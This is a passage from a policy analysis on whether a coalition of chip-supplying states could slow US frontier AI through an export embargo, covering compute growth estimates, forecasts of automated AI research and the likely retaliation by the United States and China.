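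Taiwan can require export licences for strategic technology and ban trade with a particular country for national security. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. It suspended the restrictions two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. This is evidence that Taiwan has the legal power to restrict chip exports, but not that it would use that power against the United States, because it depends on the United States for its defence and has no comparable dependence on South Africa.

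None of these governments can directly close a factory in the United States. They could stop the parent companies from sending equipment, materials and technical help, but the US government could order the local subsidiary to keep operating. American export law also covers many chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, under the foreign direct product rule.

Chatham House calls ASML a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands. Sim and colleagues doubt that a small state can bargain with it freely, because the US government has shaped Dutch decisions about ASML and cutting the company off from one of its few major markets could ruin it. They advise countries with such chokepoints to preserve them as a deterrent within a coalition of allies. This supports joint action, but the coalition they have in mind would normally include the United States.

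### The smallest effective coalition

In theory, Japan alone might be able to stop leading-edge chip production by withholding photoresist and mask blanks from factories everywhere, because no other country could quickly replace those supplies. But most of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so Japan would have to wreck its neighbours' largest industries to put pressure on the United States.

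The coalition would need Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as members, unless it attacked them. Together, the three could withhold finished processors, packaging, nearly all high-bandwidth memory and the materials that American factories use. Once stocks ran out, the United States would have no ready source of new leading-edge AI chips.

If Taiwan, South Korea or Japan stayed out of the coalition, some production could continue. If Taiwan stayed out, it could keep supplying Nvidia with its own processors and Micron's memory. If South Korea stayed out, it could supply HBM for processors made in Arizona and Texas, and Intel could package them together in New Mexico. If only Japan stayed out, American factories would still have photoresist and mask blanks, and Micron could make memory chips in Hiroshima, although it would have to stack them somewhere other than Taiwan. This last route would yield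 far fewer chips than the United States gets now, so Taiwan and South Korea could cause a severe shortage without Japan.

The Netherlands would be the fourth essential member if the coalition wanted the stoppage to last. Without new EUV machines and parts from ASML, the United States could not build enough domestic capacity to replace Taiwan and South Korea. China would keep making less advanced chips on machines it already has, but it would lose the Dutch and Japanese equipment it still buys to expand production. Germany could take the Netherlands' place if it stopped Zeiss from supplying optics to ASML.

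## How soon would a cut-off slow frontier AI?

If a coalition kept all new AI chips from reaching the United States, American compute would stop growing within months. But the chips already in data centres would keep running for years, and developers would keep finding ways to use them more efficiently. On plausible assumptions, two years without new chips would put American developers about a year behind schedule. They could shorten that delay by moving chips from customers to researchers, and might even progress faster at first.

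### Installed chips and new chips

The oil embargo of 1973 threatened the supply of a fuel that its targets used up every day. A data centre, by contrast, can use the same AI chips for years, so an embargo stops the supply of new chips but leaves developers with the ones they already have.

Epoch AI estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's stock of AI chips, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that stock, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

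The companies that build frontier AI use much less than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world's total. These estimates are very uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which also rent chips to other customers and use some themselves.

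The stock has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's compute grew even faster, roughly quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing at its usual rate through 2026, it will exceed 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and about two thirds of that will be less than a year old.

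Few of those chips would fail soon. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports about 220 faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of training on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 9% of chips would have a fault each year, and some of those faults were temporary. Companies often replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity, but they couldn't do this if newer chips were unavailable. OpenAI already keeps the chips it rents for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

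Developers use only some of their chips to build new models. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development, including training, and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. A developer without new chips could therefore still train a bigger model than before by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers.

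### A worked example

Researchers often combine hardware and software in a single measure called effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each unit of computation. If a new training method achieves the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples without any new chips.

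Suppose that hardware normally grows 2.5-fold a year, that efficiency triples every year, and that 10% of chips fail each year. These are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic works. After two years, effective compute would have multiplied by:

- (2.5 × 3)² ≈ 56 without an embargo
- (0.9 × 3)² ≈ 7.3 with no new chips

Developers under the embargo would have about an eighth of the effective compute they had expected, but seven times as much as they had when the embargo began. Without the embargo, they would have reached that level after one year, so they would be one year behind schedule.

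Published estimates change this only a little. If hardware grew 3.3-fold, effective compute would have grown 98-fold without an embargo, so the same 7.3-fold growth with one would leave developers 14 months behind. If no chips failed, the delay would be only a month shorter.

Efficiency is harder to measure. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, close to the assumed tripling. But the true halving time could be as short as five months or as long as 14, which would make the delay 11 or 17 months respectively.

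Developers could also move chips from customers to research. The table shows the effect after two years, using 3.3-fold hardware growth, a tripling of efficiency and 10% failures. Research hardware and effective compute both start at 1. The table assumes that all five developers divide their chips as OpenAI did in 2025.

| Case | Research hardware | Effective compute | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
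| No embargo | 10.9 | 98 | None |
| Embargo, chips divided as before | 0.8 | 7.3 | 14 months |
| Embargo, developers use all their chips for research | 1.6 | 15 | 10 months |
| Embargo, all chips of the five cloud companies go to research | 3.8 | 34 | 6 months |

The last case would require something like a wartime order from the US government, because it would shut down most commercial AI and many other services. Some of the chips are in other countries, and a coalition member could switch off those on its territory. The case in which developers use all their own chips is more realistic, though they would lose the income that pays for much of their research.

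Moving chips from serving customers to research takes effect much sooner than an embargo does. A developer that stopped serving customers would immediately double its research hardware, which would normally take seven months. For about the first six months of the embargo, it would have more research hardware than it would have had without one. If all the cloud companies' chips went to research, this advantage would last about 14 months.

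The import restrictions on AI services that Amadori and his co-authors propose would reduce developers' income, but they would also free the chips that had served customers in coalition countries, and developers could use those chips for research. A coalition that mainly wanted to slow research in the first year might do better to keep buying the services.

### What the coalition withholds

How soon the stock stops growing depends on how many stages of production lie between the withheld good and a working data centre. The times below are rough estimates based on how long each stage takes, and they assume that nobody outside the coalition makes up the shortage.

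| Good withheld | What continues for a while | When compute growth would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Installation of chips already delivered | 1–3 months |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Production from stored memory | 3–6 months |
| Photoresist for chip factories | Production from stocks, and wafers already started | 6–12 months |
| Spare parts and servicing | Machines whose parts have not worn out | 1–2 years |
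| New lithography machines | All existing factories | 2 years or more |

Withholding finished chips would slow frontier AI soonest. Some chips would already be in warehouses or waiting for a building with enough power, but after seven months without deliveries a typical developer would have only about half the compute it had planned. If the coalition withheld only memory, any factory that could still assemble AI chips would keep doing so until its memory stocks ran out.

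A shortage of photoresist would take longer to affect data centres. A wafer can take six months to finish, and a factory that ran out of photoresist would still complete the wafers that had passed their last lithography step. The chips from those wafers would then need packaging, testing and installation.

Factories would lose production gradually if they could not get spare parts. If each EUV machine needed a new collector mirror once a year, a factory with 12 machines and no spare mirrors would lose about one machine a month. It could keep some machines running with parts from others, and it would probably reserve the working machines for its most valuable products, including AI processors.

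New lithography machines matter least in the short run. Chipmakers had bought roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, so losing ASML's planned output for 2026 would leave them with about a sixth fewer than planned. New machines also need months of installation and testing before they produce chips. Compute has grown far faster than the number of machines. Much of that growth has come from better chip designs, and from chipmakers using more of their capacity for AI and less for phones and other products. They could continue that shift without new machines.

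Withholding the machines could prolong a chip embargo by holding back new American factories, but it could not substitute for one.

A ban on finished chips would hurt China less than the United States, because American controls already limit the chips China can buy. China's share of the world's AI compute is small, although Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects it to reach about 15% by 2031. Withholding photoresist and parts for China's older lithography machines would do more damage, but only after many months. In the meantime, China could keep making some chips while American compute stood still, which would narrow the American lead.

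### Stockpiling

Once a threat became public, the targets would try to buy more before the embargo began, but how much this helped would depend on the good. Developers install new AI chips as fast as they can, so any extra chips would mostly go into data centres rather than storage. American companies also couldn't increase their purchases much, because they already get about 72% of new AI compute. Even if they outbid everyone else for the rest, their deliveries would rise by less than 40%.

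Memory is easier to store, but American companies use it quickly. Nvidia's newest chips use eight HBM stacks each, so a stockpile the size of China's, which has supplied Huawei into 2026, would last Nvidia less than three months at its 2026 rate of production. Photoresist spoils too soon to stockpile, and ASML has no spare EUV machines to sell. Spare parts are probably the best thing to stockpile, since a year's supply of mirrors would delay the effect of that part of the embargo by a year.

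The larger problem with advance warning is that the stock of chips keeps growing. If a year passed between the threat and the embargo, the United States would have about three times as many chips, even without stockpiling.

### Can AI keep improving without new chips?

The worked example assumes that efficiency would keep tripling every year without new hardware. That probably overstates how fast the developers would progress, because past efficiency gains came while hardware was growing too.

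Some of those gains depended on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual inventions had contributed. Their experiments, combined with published results on other inventions, explained less than a 100-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, whereas the estimate by Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000-fold. They attributed most of the difference to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows as developers use more compute, so developers who could not increase their hardware would gain less from such inventions.

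Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the rate of software progress depends on research labour *L* and research compute *C*:

rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

After a year without new chips, *C* would be 27% of what it would otherwise have been (0.9 ÷ 3.3). With the same labour, software progress would then run at 56% of its normal rate, falling to 31% after two years. Adding this to the worked example increases the two-year delay from 14 months to 18, or from 10 to 12 if developers use all their own chips for research. These delays may be overestimates. Research gets harder partly because people have already found the easy improvements, and under an embargo they would use those up more slowly.

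Developers could try to make up for missing chips with more labour. In the same model, keeping software progress at its normal rate after one year would take about 2.9 times the research labour they would otherwise have had. They could not hire that many experienced researchers, so AI would have to do most of the extra work.

AI already does a large amount of research work. At OpenAI, AI agents perform 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The top tenth of its researchers by AI use each use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These agents run on chips, so an embargo would limit AI labour as well as experiments.

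How soon a cut-off would slow frontier AI depends heavily on whether AI can do the inventive part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score.

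Newer models had probably learned about the human method from their training data, but they still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain obstacles. Their test covers a single invention, and they expect models to improve quickly.

Google has given conflicting accounts of what drives its progress. Its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says the company attributed the model's unusually large gains to more compute and organisational investment. If so, an embargo would have removed one of the main causes of those gains. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29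 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's progress. The safety report is the more careful assessment, though AI's contribution may have grown since October.

The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger contribution from AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company's internal information and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most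 informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for their experiments, and those chips would account for part of it. He puts AI's share below half and concludes that limits on research compute would be more effective than METR's estimate suggests. That strengthens the case for a chip embargo. But his model implies that ten times as much AI labour would make software progress 3.5 times as fast even with no extra chips, so an embargo could not guarantee a slowdown once AI could do most of the research.

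### Forecasts as a deadline

Whether a one-year delay matters depends on how soon AI can automate AI research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said its forecasts had become only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months later it changed them sharply, mainly because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

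One of their simple extrapolations gives July or September 2027, others give late 2027 or mid-2028, and their more detailed model gives February 2027. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. These forecasts rely heavily on METR's report, so Tadepalli's criticism applies to them too. The results from Epoch AI and Google are also reasons to expect a later date.

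Suppose an embargo on all new chips began in January 2027, and that a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise have arrived that September. Under the table's assumptions, developers that divided their chips as before would reach the same effective compute in about September 2028. Developers that moved all their chips to research would reach it in January 2028, four months late. If the US government gave them the cloud companies' chips as well, the embargo would not delay them at all.

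The embargo would cause a longer delay if the forecasts were too early. If the same system would otherwise have arrived in January 2030, developers using all their chips for research would not reach that level of effective compute until 2033. This assumes that the embargo held completely for six years and that American factories never replaced the missing supplies, which is unlikely because they could probably make their own memory within three to five years. Even a two- or three-year embargo could still delay a 2030 system by more than a year.

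A coalition that expects automated AI research in 2027 or 2028 would therefore have to withhold finished chips and memory almost immediately. Withholding new lithography machines would take effect too late to matter. If the coalition acted after a company had automated its research, the embargo could still limit how many AI researchers and experiments the company could run, but those researchers would also be working on ways to need fewer chips.

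## How could the great powers strike back?

The United States and China could hurt a coalition of smaller states within days or weeks, while the coalition's chip embargo would take many months to delay frontier AI. The US government could cut off cloud services, freeze money and withhold military support. China could stop exports of rare earths and cheap electronic parts. Europe has ways to retaliate in turn, but the states that could slow AI soonest are also the most exposed to retaliation.

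### The talks over ASML

No small state has tried to withhold chip-making machines from the United States. In the closest case, from 2022 to 2024, the US government pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its best DUV immersion machines, which print fine circuit patterns on chips. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a Harvard scholar who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, asked senior former US and Dutch officials whether ASML had given the Dutch any power in those talks.

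| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of 11 types of American chip-making equipment to China and asks allies to follow |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the matter with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's three best DUV immersion models |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
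| October 2023 | The US claims authority over two older ASML models |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the newer models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of the two older models |
| December 2024 | The US extends its controls to ASML machines re-exported from other countries |

Some of this suggests that the Dutch had leverage. The United States restricted its own companies first, which hurt Lam Research most, and a senior American official called that step a "down payment". ASML kept shipping to China for a year after the January deal, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

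Dylan thinks the appearance is misleading. The US government would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had also agreed in advance on the timing of each step. The Dutch government revoked the licences soon after American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping. Even when it took over licensing for the older models, it was adopting rules the United States had already imposed, as Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* points out.

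Several former American officials told Dylan that they should have moved faster. They could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Some had worried that foreign companies would respond by designing American parts out of their products. The United States held back mainly because President Biden was committed to alliances. None of the American officials said they had feared Dutch retaliation.

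Interviews like these are better evidence of what officials remember than of what would have influenced them. Former officials may prefer to recall being loyal to allies rather than worried about them. More importantly, the Netherlands never threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, so nobody had to decide how to respond. The Dutch government also had less at stake. It was protecting a company's sales to China, whereas a government that feared extinction might accept much larger losses. The interviews do show that Dutch control of a chokepoint did not by itself make the United States cautious.

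Dylan derives three conditions for leverage from this case. The great power must be unable to replace the good easily. Cutting off the good must harm the great power more than it harms the smaller state. And the smaller state must be able to withstand escalation, including in areas such as finance and defence, for as long as the dispute matters. ASML clearly meets only the first condition. A coalition that included Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would come closer to meeting the second, but it would still have to withstand escalation by the great powers.

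### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

Two American rules can apply even when a Dutch company ships a Dutch machine to China. Under the simpler one, a foreign product usually needs a US licence to go to China if American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023 the US government lowered that threshold to zero for two ASML models when the buyer was an advanced chip factory, so a single American part was enough to require a licence.

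The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American parts. It depends on whether the maker used American technology, software or equipment. For ASML it works like this:

1. The US Commerce Department identifies American technology behind the machine. For an EUV machine, it could point to the light source, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. It could also point to the patent licence from the US Department of Energy under which ASML builds the machines, or to the chips inside them, whose designers used American software.
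2. The department issues a regulation that names the machine and the countries or factories that may not have it.
3. ASML then needs an American licence to ship the machine, even from the Netherlands, and the department can refuse.
4. If ASML ships it anyway, the US government can fine the company, seize its American assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

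Because almost every chip designer uses American software, the third kind of link alone could bring most modern machines under the rule.

The rule only lets the Commerce Department block shipments, so if the Dutch government withheld EUV machines from American customers, the department could not force ASML to deliver them. It could only threaten ASML's other business, for instance by denying it light sources. Denying them would also stop deliveries of EUV machines to the Taiwanese and South Korean factories that make chips for American companies. Dylan calls this "mutually assured destruction at best".

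That threat would deter a coalition trying to slow AI less than it would deter a government seeking better terms of trade. Closing ASML's production line would ruin the Netherlands' most valuable company, but it would also slow chipmaking, which is what the coalition wants. The same would be true if American equipment makers stopped servicing factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The US government would therefore have good reason to retaliate outside the chip industry.

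The United States could also take supplies already on its own soil. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies in the country to fill government orders first, and that would cover TSMC's factories in Arizona and ASML's spare parts in American warehouses. A more desperate government might use force abroad, as Japan did in 1941 when it ran short of oil.

### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers are now trying to make this kind of pressure on allies automatic. In April, four U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) to keep advanced chip-making equipment out of China. As introduced, the bill would give allied suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking verifiable steps.

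After that, the Commerce Department itself would have to impose American controls on the ally's equipment. It could control any foreign product with any American content, or with chips presumably designed or made using American technology. If an ally adopted its own controls and later weakened them, the department would have to restore the American ones within 60 days. Past presidents could choose whether to coerce allies this way, and Biden mostly chose not to, but the bill would remove most of that choice.

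The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including it and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). This was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators softened one part, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned outright from doing so.

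ASML expects to make about 20% of its sales in China this year. The MATCH Act, a US bill to curb those sales, would put up to $9 billion at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby the commerce secretary and lawmakers over the bill (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). In November he told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The parliament also wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

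If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and to ask the United States not to enforce the law, according to a Reuters report cited by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, has sided with the Dutch, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, People's Daily Online, 2026).

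This is firmer language than Dutch ministers used in 2023, when the government responded to the new American controls by raising them in Brussels, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*. But the Netherlands is defending its right to sell machines, and joining an embargo on both great powers would mean giving up the Chinese sales it is fighting for, as well as its American sales.

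Blaming the United States may also now do less to protect the Dutch government from Chinese retaliation. In 2023 it could tell China that the United States had forced it to act, which Dylan thinks protected it. But in April 2026 China's government gave itself the power to take countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the countries that made them, as People's Daily Online notes.

### Tariffs and finance

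In 2025 the US government used tariffs against nearly every likely member of a chip coalition. The European Union, Japan and South Korea each accepted a 15% tariff on most of their exports, and none of them retaliated. Japan also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, defended the European deal partly by arguing that Europe needed American help with its security and Ukraine.

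Presidents have since lost some of their freedom to do this. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. Other laws still allow tariffs, including one for national security, but most require an investigation first or limit the tariffs' rate and duration.

Even a complete loss of the American market would do limited economic damage to most members. Exports of goods to the United States are worth about 3% of GDP in the European Union, slightly more in Japan and about 7% in South Korea. Based on the average that Bernstein and colleagues estimated, losing all of that trade would cost the EU about 1% of its GDP over five years and South Korea about 2%. Taiwan is much more exposed, with exports to the United States worth more than a fifth of its GDP in 2025, but many of those exports are AI servers and chips that it would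 already be withholding under the sanctions.

Financial sanctions work faster. The US government can put a foreign company, bank or official on a sanctions list, which bars Americans from doing business with them. Foreign banks usually drop them too, because they can't risk losing access to dollars. In August 2025 the US government listed Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. He says American companies such as Amazon and PayPal closed his accounts, and even some banks in Europe stopped serving him. A government could do the same to the ministers who signed an embargo, or to the companies that obeyed it.

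European law has offered companies little protection from American sanctions. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Large companies such as the French oil producer Total left Iran anyway, because they valued their American business more. A chip embargo would be easier to enforce than that ban, since customs officers can stop a lithography machine at the border, but officials could not make Total invest in Iran. Companies would still lobby hard against any embargo that exposed them to American sanctions.

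Smaller states could also apply financial pressure. Japan, for example, owns more than $1 trillion of US government debt, and selling it quickly would raise American borrowing costs. But the sale would also reduce the value of Japan's remaining holdings and push up the yen, which would hurt Japanese exporters.

### Cloud services and military protection

Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 70% of the European cloud market. Ministries, hospitals and banks keep records and run their daily work on those companies' computers. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models took effect at once, and a similar order for cloud services would do far more damage. Many of these institutions could move to other providers, but it would take a year or two.

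Under such an order, the American companies would lose many of their best customers, and the customers who stayed would be slow to trust them again. But during a chip embargo, the order would also free those companies' computers for AI research.

The threat of losing American military support is the most serious pressure on several of the states the coalition needs most. In March 2025 the US government suspended weapons deliveries to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. About a week later Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both. Ukraine was at war, so it felt the loss immediately. South Korea and Japan would have more time, but they rely on American forces and nuclear weapons to deter North Korea and China. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and has no treaty that obliges anyone to defend it.

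An American president would find it hard to fully carry out a threat to withdraw military protection. The United States uses its bases in Japan to counter China, and if it abandoned Taiwan, TSMC's factories could be destroyed or fall under Chinese control. But even a Taiwanese government that expected a bluff would have to take the threat seriously, because if it were wrong, it could face China without American help.

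### Rare earths and Nexperia

China's best weapon is its control of rare earths. It has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine these metals and makes more than 90% of the magnets that use them, according to *Relearning the Language of Power*, a report for the Geostrategic Europe Taskforce (Barth and Eisl, 2026). Electric motors and ASML's machines both need such magnets.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets made from them, to any country. China issued the licences slowly, and within two months some European and Japanese car and parts factories had stopped production.

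The controls that China announced that October resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review licence applications case by case for products used to make advanced chips. China suspended these controls for a year in its truce with the United States but kept its April controls. If the October controls had taken full effect, ASML might have needed permission from both the United States and China to export a machine from the Netherlands.

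Japan has more experience of this pressure than any other likely member. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held back rare earth shipments to Japan. The Japanese government then built stockpiles and financed a mine in Australia. China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90% to about 60%, but this took more than a decade. In January 2026, after Japan's prime minister spoke of a possible military response to an attack on Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses, which include many rare earth products, if they might strengthen Japan's armed forces.

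The Nexperia dispute shows how fast China can act against a European government. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips, many of which sell for a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister took control of the company's major decisions because he feared Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China barred Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting. About 70% of the company's chips went through China for packaging, and carmakers had few quick substitutes. Honda was cutting production in North America before the end of October.

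China began to allow some chip exports in November, after its truce with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after he had intervened, and called this a gesture of goodwill. The truce probably did as much to free the exports as anything the Dutch government did. The Netherlands had also acted alone, apparently without expecting China's response. A coalition could stockpile cheap parts beforehand, if it knew which of the thousands of parts it buys from China would matter.

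### How often targets retaliate

These episodes are recent and memorable, so they may make retaliation seem more common than it is. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, a University of Oxford study, Mertens measured how often a target responds with sanctions of its own. He used the TIES dataset, which ends in 2005, and counted a countersanction whenever the target imposed sanctions on a sender within a year. He found 73 countersanctions, or about one for every 15 sanctions imposed in his main sample.

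About a fifth of sanctions came from senders whose combined economies were smaller than the target's. Simply comparing retaliation rates would understate the danger to these senders, because a weak state that expects retaliation may never impose sanctions. Mertens therefore jointly modelled whether the sender carries out its threat and whether the target then retaliates.

| Sender's economy | Risk of countersanctions, acting alone | Risk with an international organisation's support |
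|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have an economy about a quarter the size of America's, which would put them in the second row. With the rest of the European Union, Britain and Canada, the coalition's economy would be roughly as large as America's, though still much smaller than those of the United States and China combined.

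Mertens suggests two reasons why an organisation's support might protect weak senders. The target may fear that the organisation's other members will join in, and it may look unreasonable if it punishes a measure that a respected body has endorsed. In 2015, for example, the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose sanctions on the United States over meat labels. The United States did not retaliate, although its economy was almost seven times as large as theirs combined. Mertens also cites the Arab oil embargo, which the producers coordinated through their own organisation. The embargo is encouraging for the treaty plan because the United States did not belong to the producers' organisation, just as it would not belong to the treaty's.

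Neither percentage in the second row is a realistic forecast for an embargo on AI chips. Many of the cases are minor trade disputes, in which the target had little reason to escalate. The study also counts only sanctions as retaliation, so it would miss a withdrawal of troops. It treats 1973 as a case without retaliation, although American officials discussed seizing Arab oil fields. Organisations may prefer to support sanctions that are unlikely to provoke anyone, but Mertens tried to correct for this and still found that organisations' support helped weak senders most. The relative risks are therefore more useful than the absolute ones, and they are another reason to act through an established body such as the European Union.

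### What Europe could do in return

Barth and Eisl argue that Europe underestimates its strength. Using trade records from 2021 to 2023, they found 67 products for which the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU, and 41 for which China does. The products include insulin, ingredients for medicines, and machines for farming and papermaking. If Japan joined export controls on the United States, it would add 17 products. Canada would add much more, raising the EU's leverage over the United States by 138% by their measure.

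These figures probably overstate the pressure Europe could apply, because they leave out what American factories make. Eli Lilly, an American company, is one of the world's largest insulin makers. Few European governments would withhold medicine from patients to win a dispute about AI. A shortage of papermaking machines would inconvenience American industry but wouldn't worry the people who decide AI policy. The list is more useful for deterring tariffs than for stopping frontier AI.

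Since the end of 2023, the EU has had a legal tool for retaliation called the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. The European Commission has up to four months to examine a case, and the member governments then decide whether it amounts to coercion. That decision requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the population, so no single government can veto it. If talks with the other country fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, export controls, or limits on investment, public contracts and services. The whole process could take most of a year. Barth and Eisl want to make the instrument easier to activate.

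The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is defensive, so the EU could hardly use it to justify an embargo on American AI if the United States had not coerced it first. If the United States then retaliated to make the EU change its AI policy, that might count as coercion.

The EU came close to using its Anti-Coercion Instrument in January 2026. On 17 January President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, including Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. They would start at 10% in February, rise to 25% in June and stay until the United States could buy Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. France called for the EU to use the instrument, the EU had tariffs ready on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament stopped work on approving the 2025 trade deal. On 20 January American share prices fell by about 2%. The next day Trump met Mark Rutte, by then head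 of NATO, announced the outline of an agreement on Arctic security and dropped the tariffs.

The episode shows that a united Europe can sometimes make an American president retreat within days, before it has imposed any measures. But nobody can say how much of the retreat was due to the EU's threats, the fall in share prices or Rutte's diplomacy. Trump also gave up very little by withdrawing a threat he had made four days earlier. Barth and Eisl call the defence of Greenland a temporary success.

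### Who would lose more, and how soon?

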